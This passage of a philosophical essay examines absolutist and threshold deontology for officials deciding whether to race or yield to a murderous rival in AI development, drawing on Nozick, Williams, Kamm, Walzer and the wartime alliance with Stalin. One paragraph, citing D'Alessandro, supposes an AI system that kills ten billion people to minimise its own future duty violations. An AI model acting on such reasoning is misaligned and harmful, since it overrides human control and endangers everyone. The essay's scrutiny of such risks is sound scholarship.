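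Nozick argued that because people are separate, nobody may sacrifice them for other ends without their consent. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person gets the benefit. Society is not a larger person who can make that bargain. When a government sacrifices one citizen for others, it uses that citizen for the others' benefit, and the citizen has no other life in which to be compensated.

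On this view, officials must not help a mass murderer gain power, even if refusing leads to more deaths, because helping sacrifices some people's lives to save others.

Appealing to Nozick's political constraints has two problems. The constraints mainly forbid physical aggression, and officials who yield attack nobody. Nozick also described as consistent, without endorsing it, the view that people who fail to protect your rights do not thereby violate them. On that view, a country that slows down, and so stops shielding the world from a rival, violates nobody's rights. Giving a known murderer weapons or research looks worse, but a defender of refusal needs an additional principle about complicity to condemn it.

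The other problem is that Nozick did not commit himself to absolutism. In a footnote he hoped "largely to avoid" the question of whether people may violate constraints to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and extinction is an obvious candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never explained why rights should always outweigh wellbeing, except perhaps when such horrors are at stake. The entry also finds a gap earlier in the argument. Even if one person's loss cannot be balanced against another's gain, so that nobody has to make sacrifices for the common good, it doesn't follow that imposing a sacrifice wrongs the victim. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson similarly accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons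 is a good reason to reject some trades, but rejecting all of them needs further argument.

### Williams on integrity

Williams cared less about rights than about the person who has to act. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, he describes Jim, a traveller who arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself, in which case the others will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill them all. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* reproduces a version in which the captives and the other villagers beg Jim to accept.

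A utilitarian thinks Jim should obviously shoot. Williams traced this to a doctrine of "negative responsibility", on which people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so Jim would be responsible for the twenty deaths if he refused. Williams replied that this leaves out the captain and Pedro, who decide to kill and then do it. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he put more emphasis on a second objection, that thinking like a utilitarian destroys a person's integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and a utilitarian has to abandon them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the best outcome.

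Williams's other example is closer to the choice about AI. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. An engineer asked to help a murderous government's laboratory is in a similar position. On Williams's account, engineers who have organised their lives around opposing such governments cannot be expected to drop that commitment because somebody else has made refusal dangerous.

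But Williams did not defend an absolute rule. He thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, and objected to the idea that the answer was obvious. His point about other people's deeds also weakens the case for the prohibition. If officials yield and the ruler commits murder, the murders depend on the ruler's decisions, as the twenty deaths depend on Pedro's. If the officials race and lose control of their own system, the thing they built kills everyone without anyone else deciding to kill. So by Williams's distinction, racing may make them more responsible than yielding does. They could avoid both charges by neither racing nor helping, but then the rival may well win anyway.

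Integrity also depends on what someone is committed to, and an official may care about humanity's survival above everything else. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) discusses a later essay in which Williams imagined fair-minded, far-sighted aliens who conclude that things on Earth will never improve unless they remove human beings. Williams thought people would be right to resist, even if they could not fault the aliens' impartial reasoning. Someone who agrees might think the real betrayal would be a refusal that led to extinction.

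### The people a ruler would kill or govern

The victims' complaint may be a better basis for the prohibition than anyone's integrity. Suppose that any mass murderer who took control would kill every member of some minority and spare everyone else. In the earlier example, yielding would then raise most people's chance of survival from 70% to 90% but lower the minority's from 63% to 45%.

Nozick objected to this sort of trade. The officials make most people safer by making the minority less safe, and the minority gets nothing in return. Its members can also reasonably object to how they would die, because being hunted down by a government that others helped to power is different from dying in a shared disaster.

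But the minority's complaint weakens as extinction becomes more likely. In the version where racing gives only a 40% chance of survival, the minority's chance is 36% if the officials race and 45% if they yield, so yielding is safer even for the people the ruler would murder. If racing meant certain extinction, the minority would have nothing to lose if the officials yielded. The victims' claims therefore support the prohibition best when the stakes are moderate, but an absolutist needs it to hold even when they are extreme.

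Survivors of the ruler's massacre and the families of the dead also have a serious claim that nobody should reward the killing with power over the world. But if refusal leads to extinction, the survivors would die as well.

People who would live under the ruler without having agreed to it also have a complaint. If power is legitimate only with consent, officials have no right to give a murderer power over people who never accepted it. But those people have not agreed to a 30% risk of death from racing either. Jim's captives begged him to take the captain's offer. Many people might likewise beg officials to yield, and it would be odd to refuse on their behalf against their wishes.

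Nozick's own account of compensation makes this argument weaker still. In one chapter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he allowed people to cross someone's boundaries without consent if they leave that person no worse off. A murdered person can't be compensated, but someone who lives under a tyrant and would otherwise be dead may well be better off. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick took the stricter view that a right includes control over what happens, not just protection against loss. On that view, the lack of consent counts against yielding, but also against gambling with everyone's life. This seems to support asking people, where there is time, more than refusing on their behalf.

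### The paradox of deontology

In 1982 Samuel Scheffler asked why, if murder is so terrible, we should forbid a murder that would prevent five others. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology. The same question arises about helping one ruler who commits atrocities in order to keep out two others. It also arises about extinction caused by recklessness, because developers who recklessly wiped out humanity would have killed eight billion people.

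The most popular reply, according to D'Alessandro, is that constraints are agent-relative. Each person has a duty not to kill, which is different from a duty to reduce the number of killings in the world. Likewise, the officials have a duty not to themselves help murderers gain power. If they refuse and someone else then does something worse, only that person has broken the duty.

This reply still works formally when refusal ends in extinction, because a duty about what the officials do does not depend on how many people survive. But it comes close to restating the rule. Nozick noted that someone could produce the same verdicts by giving infinite negative weight to "my violating rights" and only ordinary weight to everyone else's violations, and he called such devices gimmicky. The officials still need a reason to care so much more about their own part in a murder than about eight billion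 deaths. D'Alessandro cites Richard Yetter Chappell's objection that if it matters that I do not kill innocent people, it surely also matters that fewer people do. An absolutist who accepts this has a reason against refusing that grows with the number of deaths, and it is not clear why that reason could never outweigh the duty.

Agent-relative duties also leave open what to do about one's own future violations. Suppose the officials expect that if they refuse now, the rival will win anyway and force them to help with much worse crimes. Some philosophers think the officials should yield, because people have a duty to commit a smaller violation if that is the only way to keep themselves from committing more later. Others hold that people should reduce their future violations only by permissible means. An absolutist has to take the second position, because the first would require officials to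 break the prohibition whenever they expected that refusing would lead them to commit worse violations.

Frances Kamm bases her reply on the victims rather than the agent. She argues that human beings have a high moral status that includes being inviolable, which means that nobody may use them in certain ways, even to save more people. Whether someone has this status depends on what others are permitted to do to them, not on what actually happens. If a murderer kills five people, the five were still inviolable, because killing them was wrong. But if it were permissible to kill one person to save the five, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five, so refusing to kill the one respects a status that all six share.

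The appeal to inviolability gives an absolutist a real answer to the charge of caring only about clean hands. Critics, including Shelly Kagan, have asked why being inviolable should matter more than being "saveable", which means that others must rescue you even if they have to harm someone else to do it. If permission to kill one person to save five would make everyone less inviolable, it would also make everyone more saveable.

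Extinction makes Kagan's question much more pressing. Kamm's view does not strictly need survivors, because the last people would die with their status intact, and she does not want anyone to maximise the number of people who have it. But the reason for valuing the status was that it is good for people to be beings whom others may not sacrifice. If a refusal kills everyone, including the people the ruler would have murdered, nobody is left to benefit from that respect or to keep giving it. The refusal may still be right, but it is hard to say that it is for the victims' sake.

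It is also unclear whether helping a ruler uses the victims as a means. If the rival demands that the officials execute an innocent person, that person's death is the means of saving everyone else, so inviolability clearly applies and Kamm's reply is strong. But the choice usually involves a ruler who will commit murders later for ideological reasons, and those murders contribute nothing to humanity's survival. In that case, an absolutist again has to explain why contributing to someone else's violation is as bad as committing it.

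### Does a strict constraint forbid almost everything?

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill published an argument in 2021 that appears to show that ordinary constraints forbid people to do almost anything. Their "paralysis argument", which D'Alessandro sets out, goes roughly as follows:

1. Many everyday acts change who will exist. Someone who drives to the supermarket delays other drivers by a few seconds, which slightly changes when some of them conceive children, and so which children they have.
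2. The driver has partly caused those children to exist, and has therefore partly caused what happens to them, what they do to others, and everything their descendants do and suffer. Over the centuries this will include many deaths.
3. The drive will also lead to many benefits, but there is no reason to expect these to be vastly greater than the harms.
4. Deontologists usually hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing similar benefits. An act that causes both is wrong unless the benefits are far greater.
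5. So the drive is wrong.
6. People who stay at home merely allow harms to happen, and deontologists usually think that is much less serious than causing them.
7. So people should do as little as possible.

Mogensen and MacAskill argue that, rather than stay at home, deontologists should either revise their principles or accept that they should devote themselves to improving the far future.

The prohibition faces a similar problem. If it forbids every act that contributes to the rise of a ruler who commits atrocities, it forbids driving to the supermarket, because the delay it causes might lead to the birth of a future dictator.

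A defender of the prohibition should accept that harms can count as yours even when they come about through someone else's free choice. Mogensen and MacAskill argue for this with the example of an arms trader. Denying it would avoid paralysis, but it would also mean giving up the prohibition, because the harm done by helping a murderer to power always comes about through the murderer's choices.

Charlotte Unruh published a better reply in 2023, which D'Alessandro thinks is correct. She argues that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when the act, judged in advance, increases somebody's risk of harm. The drive to the supermarket will lead to some deaths and prevent others, but nobody could say beforehand that it made any particular person less safe. Helping to empower a ruler who commits atrocities does make particular people less safe, so Unruh's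 principle permits the drive and keeps the objection to helping the ruler.

The case for refusing also counts against racing, because building a system that may kill everyone puts every living person at greater risk than building nothing. Officials who run a 30% risk of human extinction to avoid helping a murderer have not obviously kept to their constraints.

Absolutism also has difficulty dealing with risk. An absolute rule against helping murderers to power is clear enough when the result is certain. In the worked example, though, a murderer has a 7% chance of taking control if the officials race and a 45% chance if they yield. D'Alessandro points out that a rule against any act with some chance of serious harm would forbid practically everything. A probability cutoff avoids that, but any particular figure is arbitrary, and a cutoff alone gives no guidance when every option exceeds it.

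Cutoffs also cause problems when risks add up. Suppose officials may not do anything with more than a 5% chance of bringing an atrocity ruler to power. They approve ten shipments of computer chips, each with an independent 2% chance of doing so. Each shipment is under the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 18%. Judging each shipment separately therefore lets the officials exceed the limit, but if they add up the risks of everything they will ever do, they may soon be unable to act. D'Alessandro says that philosophers have proposed various solutions, but none has won wide acceptance.

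### When a theory makes extinction look acceptable

D'Alessandro asked whether an AI system that followed deontological principles would be safe. He argued that it might not be, because several deontological theories make human extinction look acceptable or even attractive. Someone who does not think extinction is very bad will find it much easier to uphold the prohibition when doing so would lead to extinction.

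One argument starts from the premise that causing harm is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater. Everyone who is born will experience both pain and pleasure, so if the benefits of an ordinary life are not dramatically greater than its harms, having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from the stronger claim that most lives are very bad, and accepts that it would be better if humanity died out. Most deontologists reject this conclusion, but they need to explain why the principle that makes it so wrong to harm people for the sake of others does not also make it wrong to create people.

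Arguments from consent can also imply that people should not be created. Nobody agrees to be born, and every life includes serious harms, so if imposing serious harm without consent is always wrong, parents wrong their children by having them. A defender of the prohibition who objects that future generations never agreed to live under a murderer needs an argument that doesn't also imply they should not exist at all. Contractualists, who judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, may not object to extinction in itself either. D'Alessandro cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to extinction if people chose it voluntarily. Her finding gives little support to officials who race, because the people who would die have not chosen extinction.

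According to another group of theories, numbers do not count. On a view associated with John Taurek, a million deaths are not a greater harm than one, and nobody has more reason to prevent them. Officials who believed this would have no trouble refusing to help a murderer, because eight billion deaths would weigh no more with them than one. Few people could accept that view. Anscombe claimed instead that some acts are out of the question even when the consequences of refusing are as terrible as they seem.

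D'Alessandro also shows how an agent with these beliefs might become dangerous. Suppose an AI system thinks it is wrong to create people and expects humans to use it to settle the galaxy. If it wants to minimise its own future violations, it could conclude that killing the ten billion people who might use it is better than helping to create 10²³ or 10³⁸ more. An AI system allowed to reduce its violations only by permissible means would not kill them, though it might still try to persuade people to stop having children.

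He does not accuse deontologists of wanting any of this. He suspects that most people, if they discovered that their favourite moral theory condoned a serious risk of extinction, would take that as strong evidence against that version of the theory. Many deontologists have already made a similar adjustment, and hold that the reasons against harming people are very strong but not infinitely strong. Anscombe would have rejected this test because it counts the consequences of keeping a rule against the rule. But she believed God would make sure that justice was never a mistake, and an absolutist who does not share that belief needs another reason to keep the rule when everyone will die as a result.

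## The case for a prohibition that gives way at a threshold

Many deontologists avoid that problem by replacing absolutism with threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, which allows exceptions to a constraint when the harm averted is large enough. On this view, saving a few lives, or perhaps even a few million, would not justify officials in helping a mass murderer gain power, but preventing something much worse would. It is hard to say how bad and how likely the alternative must be.

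### How a threshold works

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two people who could save lives by killing someone. Leona, the surgeon in a version of Transplant, could save five patients by killing a healthy one. Janik has learned that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston, and can stop them only by killing an innocent bystander in whose body somebody has hidden the detonator. An absolutist forbids both killings, while a threshold deontologist forbids Leona's but permits Janik's.

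Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, reluctantly came to a similar view. Writing during the Vietnam War, he mostly defended absolute limits on what soldiers may do, and he feared that once officials start calculating, they would use speculation about future freedom and peace to ease their consciences about almost anything. But he called his defence of absolutism qualified, and thought people should keep to the restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Even then, he thought breaking them might be wrong, because the world might leave an innocent person in a "moral blind alley", where every available course is wrong.

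According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that nobody may torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough lives are at risk. On this view, averting horrors counts for more than making people who are already doing well better off. Moore sets the threshold very high. Cook's *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (2017) quotes him as saying that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would reach it.

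Some philosophers doubt that a view on which constraints give way at a threshold is still deontology. Shelly Kagan classifies people as deontologists if they accept any constraints at all, including constraints that sufficiently bad consequences can override. Saul Smilansky objects that someone who lets consequences win past a certain point simply has two kinds of moral concern. Cook replies that the two concerns are far from equal, and cites Nagel's suggestion that preventing fifty deaths might justify killing one innocent person. If the threshold is fifty to one, consequences will not override the constraint in nearly any case people face.

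There are two main ways to set the threshold. Let B be the harm that breaking the constraint would avert and W the seriousness of the wrong, both measured in deaths for simplicity.

- With a fixed threshold T, breaking the constraint is permissible only if B ≥ T.
- With a proportional threshold, it is permissible only if B ≥ k × W, where k is a number greater than 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second version "sliding scale" threshold deontology, and gives the example that stepping on a snail takes much less justification than stepping on a baby. A fixed threshold has the odd result that officials need no better reason to empower a ruler who will kill 100 million people than one who will kill a thousand. A proportional threshold avoids this. If k is 50, as in Nagel's example, officials may help a ruler who would kill 10 million people only if this averts at least 500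 million deaths. Preventing certain extinction would easily meet that threshold, since more than eight billion people are alive. For a ruler who would kill 200 million, the threshold would be 10 billion deaths, which preventing certain extinction would meet only if people who have not been born yet also count.

### Larry Alexander's objections

Why should the threshold for torturing an innocent person be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand? Larry Alexander thinks that threshold deontologists have no good answer, and that any number they choose is arbitrary. (He and Moore wrote the encyclopedia's entry on deontology together, so it presents both the view and the complaint.)

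An exact threshold also means that one extra life can reverse the verdict. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and a bomb threatens 999 people. It is then forbidden to torture an innocent person to find the bomb. But if somebody drags one more bystander into the danger zone, the torture becomes permissible, and everyone in the zone survives, including the bystander. Only the torture victim ends up worse off, because their protection depended on how many people were near the bomb.

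Something like this could happen in an arms race. Officials who want to make a deal with a murderous government, but whose reasons fall just short of the threshold, could fund another reckless laboratory, wait for the risk of extinction to rise and then cite the higher risk. A sensible threshold deontologist would refuse to count any danger that people created, or deliberately failed to reduce, to get permission. This rule deals with deliberate cases, but the threshold is still a sharp line.

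One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the line is vague. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but a truckload of sand is a heap and three grains are not. Likewise, five lives are too few to justify torture and five million may be enough, even if nobody can say what to do at 1,000 or 1,100. Moore offers the analogy of water rising behind a dam, which he credits to Joseph Raz. The water spills over only when it reaches the top, but every drop raises the level. On this view, the 999th life matters as much as the thousandth, and the seemingly sudden change in the verdict comes from reasons that had been building up.

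The dam analogy explains how a threshold could exist, but Moore still has to say how high it should be. Cook argues that people should ask how serious the constraint is before looking at the consequences that might override it. This helps rank thresholds, since the one for killing should be higher than the one for lying, but it doesn't give a number. In practice a government would have to pick one, much as it picks a speed limit. That is less damaging than Larry Alexander makes it sound, because the expected-value calculation for racing or yielding also depends on a number nobody can measure precisely, v, the value of a future under an atrocity ruler.

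Another objection is that if only consequences matter above the threshold, officials who may yield to a murderous rival to prevent extinction may also hand over a list of dissidents to lower the risk by another thousandth of a percentage point. A defender can avoid this by requiring each further wrong to meet its own threshold. The officials might then be allowed to stop racing the rival but not to hand over the list.

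Larry Alexander also complains that above the threshold, the people whose sacrifice would save everyone else become expendable resources. Johnson replies that the constraint still applies after it has given way. She imagines Janik killing the bystander eagerly and proudly. We would think something was badly wrong with him, but not with a rich woman who gladly gave a million dollars to save 10,000 people. Janik should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic remorse", which includes guilt and anguish even though he had to kill the bystander, and people in his position often owe some kind of reparation.

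Johnson then argues that respect for people requires a threshold. In her second version of the case, the 10,001 people who would die if Janik refused have dignity too, and respecting them means taking them into account when deciding. Johnson thinks it is insincere to claim that Janik took them into account if no number of them could change his decision. This is a good argument against an absolutist who refuses for the sake of human dignity, but it does not show that the threshold is high. Johnson needs a separate idea, that doing harm is worse than allowing it, to explain why Leona may not kill one patient to save five.

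The remaining worry is that the proportional version is really a form of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may give exactly the same verdicts as a theory that adds up consequences but gives extra weight to wrongs the agent commits, and the inequality B ≥ k × W does look like such a theory. But the label hardly matters to someone deciding whether to help a murderer, because an official who multiplies the ruler's victims by 50 will refuse many deals that an ordinary consequentialist would accept.

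### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

The political philosopher Michael Walzer described the best-known real threshold in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that armies may not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of whole peoples, so the threat of ordinary defeat does not qualify.

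Walzer thought that Britain faced such an emergency after the fall of France in 1940, when Nazi victory looked close and bombers were almost the only way to strike at Germany. He was prepared to excuse the bombing of German cities while that remained true. But he condemned the worst raids, which came after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. He also condemned the bombing of Hiroshima, because the United States was not in comparable danger from Japan.

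Permission to help a murderous government can expire. If officials may help today because extinction is close and they have no other way to prevent it, they have to stop once either condition ceases to hold. They can stop shipments and subsidies, but they probably can't take back control of a superintelligence after handing it over. A defender of thresholds could reasonably set a much higher threshold for irreversible help.

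In a 1973 essay on the problem of "dirty hands", Walzer argued that a leader who rightly breaks a constraint still does wrong and is guilty of it. His example is a politician who opposes torture and then orders it to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer wanted the politician to give the order, but also to feel guilty and accept some form of punishment or penance. Johnson's position is close to Walzer's, except that she denies that Janik's act is wrong.

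Guilt has a practical use, because leaders who expect an inquiry or a trial afterwards have a reason to check whether the emergency is real. But officials who gave a ruler responsible for atrocities permanent control of the world would probably never face a court, and if someone risked extinction to prevent that ruler's victory, there might be no one left to hold a trial.

### The alliance with Stalin

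Democratic governments have helped a mass murderer because they thought the alternative was worse. Germany invaded Stalin's Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and that evening Churchill promised to help the Soviets. The United States soon did the same.

Allied leaders already knew a good deal about Joseph Stalin when they began sending aid to the Soviet Union. The Welsh journalist Gareth Jones had reported on the Soviet famine in 1933, and British diplomats had sent home accounts of it. The show trials of the 1930s were public, as were Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler and the invasion of eastern Poland that followed. The full numbers came out much later. Historians now think that the famine killed at least five million people and that the Soviet police shot about 680,000 in 1937 and 1938. Allied leaders learned more during the war. By Churchill's account, Stalin told him in Moscow in August 1942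 that collectivisation had meant dealing with ten million small farmers, most of whom had been "wiped out by their labourers". In 1943 Owen O'Malley, a British ambassador, concluded that Soviet forces had very probably murdered the Polish officers whose bodies German troops had found at Katyn. The aid continued, and Britain kept quiet about his conclusion in public.

By 1945 the United States had sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in goods, including more than 400,000 trucks and jeeps, roughly 14,000 aircraft and over four million tons of food. Britain sent more than 5,000 tanks and 7,000 aircraft. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that foreign aid was worth about 5% of Soviet national output in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years.

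It is harder to say what the aid averted. German planners intended to take food from the occupied Soviet Union and expected around 30 million people there to starve as a result. German forces were already murdering Jews wherever they went. Most German soldiers killed in the war died fighting the Red Army, but historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have collapsed without the aid. It stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, before most of the aid had arrived, although Alexander Hill estimates that British tanks made up 30 to 40% of the medium and heavy tanks defending the city.

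Eastern Europe suffered much of the harm. The Soviet Union imposed communist dictatorships on Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which together had nearly 90 million people, most of whom lived under those governments until 1989. It also annexed the Baltic states and deported many of their people.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that a Soviet collapse would have led to 30 million more deaths, and that Soviet victory allowed Stalin's government to kill 100,000 people in Eastern Europe whom it would not otherwise have reached. The ratio of deaths prevented to deaths enabled is then 300 to one, well above Nagel's fifty. It stays the same however much the aid raised the chance of Soviet victory, because the change in probability multiplies both numbers. But if victory also kept Stalin in power at home, where his rule led to another million deaths, the ratio falls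 to about 27 to one, and the aid fails the test.

Few people would conclude that Britain and the United States should have let Hitler win. A better conclusion is that even if fifty to one is the right ratio for killing someone yourself, the ratio for helping someone else who kills should be lower. The prohibition would then be a real constraint, but weaker than the rule against murder.

The alliance with Stalin looks harder to justify if the threshold includes Nagel's demand for certainty. The day after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told President Roosevelt that his military advisers expected Germany to win in one to three months. On that forecast, most of the aid would be wasted or captured. The Allies were very uncertain whether their help would prevent a Nazi victory, though they were fairly certain how bad one would be.

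A threshold deontologist also has to judge each act separately, and some later ones are much harder to defend. At Yalta in February 1945, Britain and the United States agreed to return Soviet citizens they had freed from German control. They returned about two million people, some by force. The Soviet authorities shot some of those returned and sent others to camps. The Western governments agreed because they wanted their own freed prisoners back from territory the Red Army held. But most of the returns took place after Germany had surrendered, when there was nothing like a supreme emergency.

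As a precedent for the choice between racing and yielding, the alliance with Stalin supports only the claim that helping a mass murderer can be right when the alternative is another mass murderer who is about to do worse. Stalin already ruled the Soviet Union, so the Allies did not put him in power there. They also kept their own armies and, from 1945, had the atomic bomb, whereas the officials in the worked example would give up the means to resist the ruler later.

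### When the harm is only probable

A threshold deontologist also needs a way to apply a constraint to acts that might or might not violate it, such as racing (a 7% chance of a ruler who commits atrocities) and yielding (a 45% chance).

One way to apply the prohibition to uncertain outcomes is to multiply the badness of the wrong by its probability. If empowering the ruler is as bad as 10 million deaths, yielding, with a 45% chance of doing so, counts as 4.5 million deaths, and racing, with a 7% chance, counts as 700,000. Another way is to forbid any act whose probability of violating the prohibition is above a limit. A 10% limit would permit racing and forbid yielding. Under multiplication, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. A limit prevents this, but it also makes a 9% risk acceptable and an 11% risk unacceptable, even if the riskier act would do far more good.

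Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), pressed the problem that risks can each fall within a limit but together exceed it, as in the example of the ten chip shipments. Their main case is a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose we may shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is no more than 0.10. Now imagine two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 0.08 chance of being innocent. Each shooting is permitted on its own. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154, so shooting both is not permitted.

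In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless it is nearly certain that he is guilty. The two skiers as a pair have no further claim, so nobody should add the two risks together.

Whether or not this reply works in the skiing case, it fails for atrocity rulers. Two shipments of computer chips that each carry a 0.08 chance of bringing a murderer to power endanger the same people. Someone in the minority that the murderer hates faces a combined risk of 0.154, and can complain about all of it.

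Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on repetition. You want to drive to a shop for running shoes, but your car will release a virus that is almost certain to find and kill the one person on Earth who isn't immune. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion. Driving is plainly wrong, yet it would be permissible if only individual risks mattered.

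Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to start with probabilities. He rejects what he calls the "multiplicative model", on which an act's rightness depends on values multiplied by probabilities. Consequentialists have a clear reason to multiply, because they aim to produce as much value as possible. A deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful doesn't have that aim, and need not agree that a 10% chance of lying is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie. Tenenbaum also argues that limits that vary with the seriousness of the duty are a version of the same model, so his criticism applies to them too.

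Tenenbaum proposes instead that a change in risk can turn an act into a different kind of act, with its own rule. Killing is one kind. Endangering someone's life is another, which a very significant good may justify. Imposing a trivial risk is a third, which small goods can justify. These kinds don't correspond to ranges of probability. Tenenbaum says he is such a terrible shot that his driving may be more likely to kill a passenger than a few shots from his gun would be to kill someone ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting counts as endangering someone's life.

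The same idea helps with risks that add up. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is about as risky as firing one revolver with four bullets in it, and splitting the risk into six acts doesn't make it more acceptable. But running a criminal justice system that will eventually convict some innocent people differs in kind from knowingly punishing one innocent person. Tenenbaum concludes that it can be wrong to perform a series of acts even if each is permissible alone, and he regards this as an advantage of his view. Officials who approve one shipment of chips may be imposing a small risk, but if they know they will approve every shipment, they have adopted a policy of supplying the regime and should judge that policy.

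This is good practical advice, though it is often unclear which acts belong together. For example, several ministries might each approve something harmless without anyone adopting a policy. The view also yields more easily than a defender of the prohibition might hope. If there is a 45% chance that a murderer takes control, the officials don't know that they are empowering one. On Tenenbaum's account, they are endangering people, which a very significant good can justify, and human survival is surely such a good.

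*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) proposes Filtered Maximization, which gives each possible outcome a "duty value" that reflects how well or badly the agent fulfils their duties in it. The agent calculates each act's expected duty value, rules out every act that falls below a cutoff, and picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. Suppose helping an atrocity ruler to power has a duty value of −1 and nothing else counts as a breach. Yielding then has an expected duty value of −0.45 and racing −0.07. With a cutoff of −0.10, the agent rules out yielding without considering its benefits.

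The filter does what an absolutist wants by allowing trade-offs only when the risk of wrongdoing is small. But much depends on which acts count as wrongdoing. If recklessly killing eight billion people is also a breach of duty, racing carries a 30% chance of such a breach and fails the filter too. In this simple form, the theory then leaves the officials with no permissible choice.

### Who bears the risk

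The calculations so far have given all deaths equal weight. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it matters who bears a risk, whether they agreed to it, and what it is for. Drawing on work by Sven Ove Hansson and others, he holds that exposing people to risk always needs a justification, and that a larger benefit to someone else does not justify a risk of extreme suffering. The worst case is risking one person's extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad.

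Knutsson compares two drivers who speed past pedestrians, one to get an injured person to hospital and prevent a lifetime of pain, and the other to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Even if the added risk to the pedestrians is the same, only the first driver has a good enough reason. Knutsson suggests that creating a happy new person may also be a pure benefit, because nobody would have suffered from not existing. He concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

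This counts heavily against yielding to a ruler who might torture people. But preventing extinction would also save people now alive from a violent death, which most of us would call preventing something bad. Knutsson's argument is at its strongest against trading the ruler's victims for vast numbers of people who don't exist yet. (He doubts that positive value exists at all, but the argument about consent doesn't require that.)

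### Astronomical stakes and finite thresholds

If officials also multiply the harm averted by its probability, a fixed threshold T allows them to break the prohibition whenever p × V ≥ T, where p is the reduction in the risk of extinction and V is the number of lives that would be lost to extinction. Even if T is a billion lives, p has to be only one in a quadrillion, given the 10²⁴ future lives that longtermists often assume. Almost any help to a murderous government could meet that condition if someone can describe a way it slightly improves humanity's chances of survival. Raising T to a trillion lives raises the required p to only one in a trillion.

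Barrington discusses a similar case, Pascal's Mugging. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back with magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, enough to make the deal worth taking even if there is only a tiny chance that he is telling the truth. A dictator's envoy could do the same by claiming that only the dictator can save humanity.

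The obvious defence is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington shows that this makes decisions depend on how people describe the possibilities. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of hitting civilians, and each ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile could hit one building, which holds 100 people, so he has to consider the danger and may not fire. Doris's could hit either of two buildings, one holding 99 people and the other 101, with a probability of 0.002 each, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. Similarly, officials who ignore probabilities below 3% would have to consider a 4% chance that "a mass murderer" takes power, but could ignore it by listing four possible murderers at 1% each.

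Another problem with this defence is that someone who treats a remote possibility as impossible won't care whether it becomes ten times less likely, or whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or everyone. The defence also doesn't apply to the worked example, where the probabilities are large.

Nagel's "extremely certain" could work better as a separate condition that large stakes can't outweigh. The more plausible reading requires certainty about the estimates. Officials would need very good evidence that the risk really is 30% and that yielding would reduce it to 10%. The envoy's story would fail this test, and so would nearly every current estimate of the risk from AI. Another reading requires that breaking the constraint be almost sure to make the difference. Yielding would fail that test because in most cases humanity would have survived or died out anyway. But this reading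 would also forbid an act with an even chance of saving eight billion people while permitting one that was sure to save a million.

Another proposal is to count only people now alive. Moore's emphasis on averting horrors and Knutsson's point about pure benefits both point toward this. With eight billion people and a threshold of a billion, officials would need to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 12.5 percentage points. The officials who yield meet that standard, but an engineer whose help to the rival would reduce the risk by one in ten billion does not. The adding-up problem then returns in reverse, because if enough engineers together could reduce the risk by 20 points, the group may help although no single member may. Anyone who thinks extinction would be much worse than eight billion deaths will also object that the proposal leaves out most of what is at stake.

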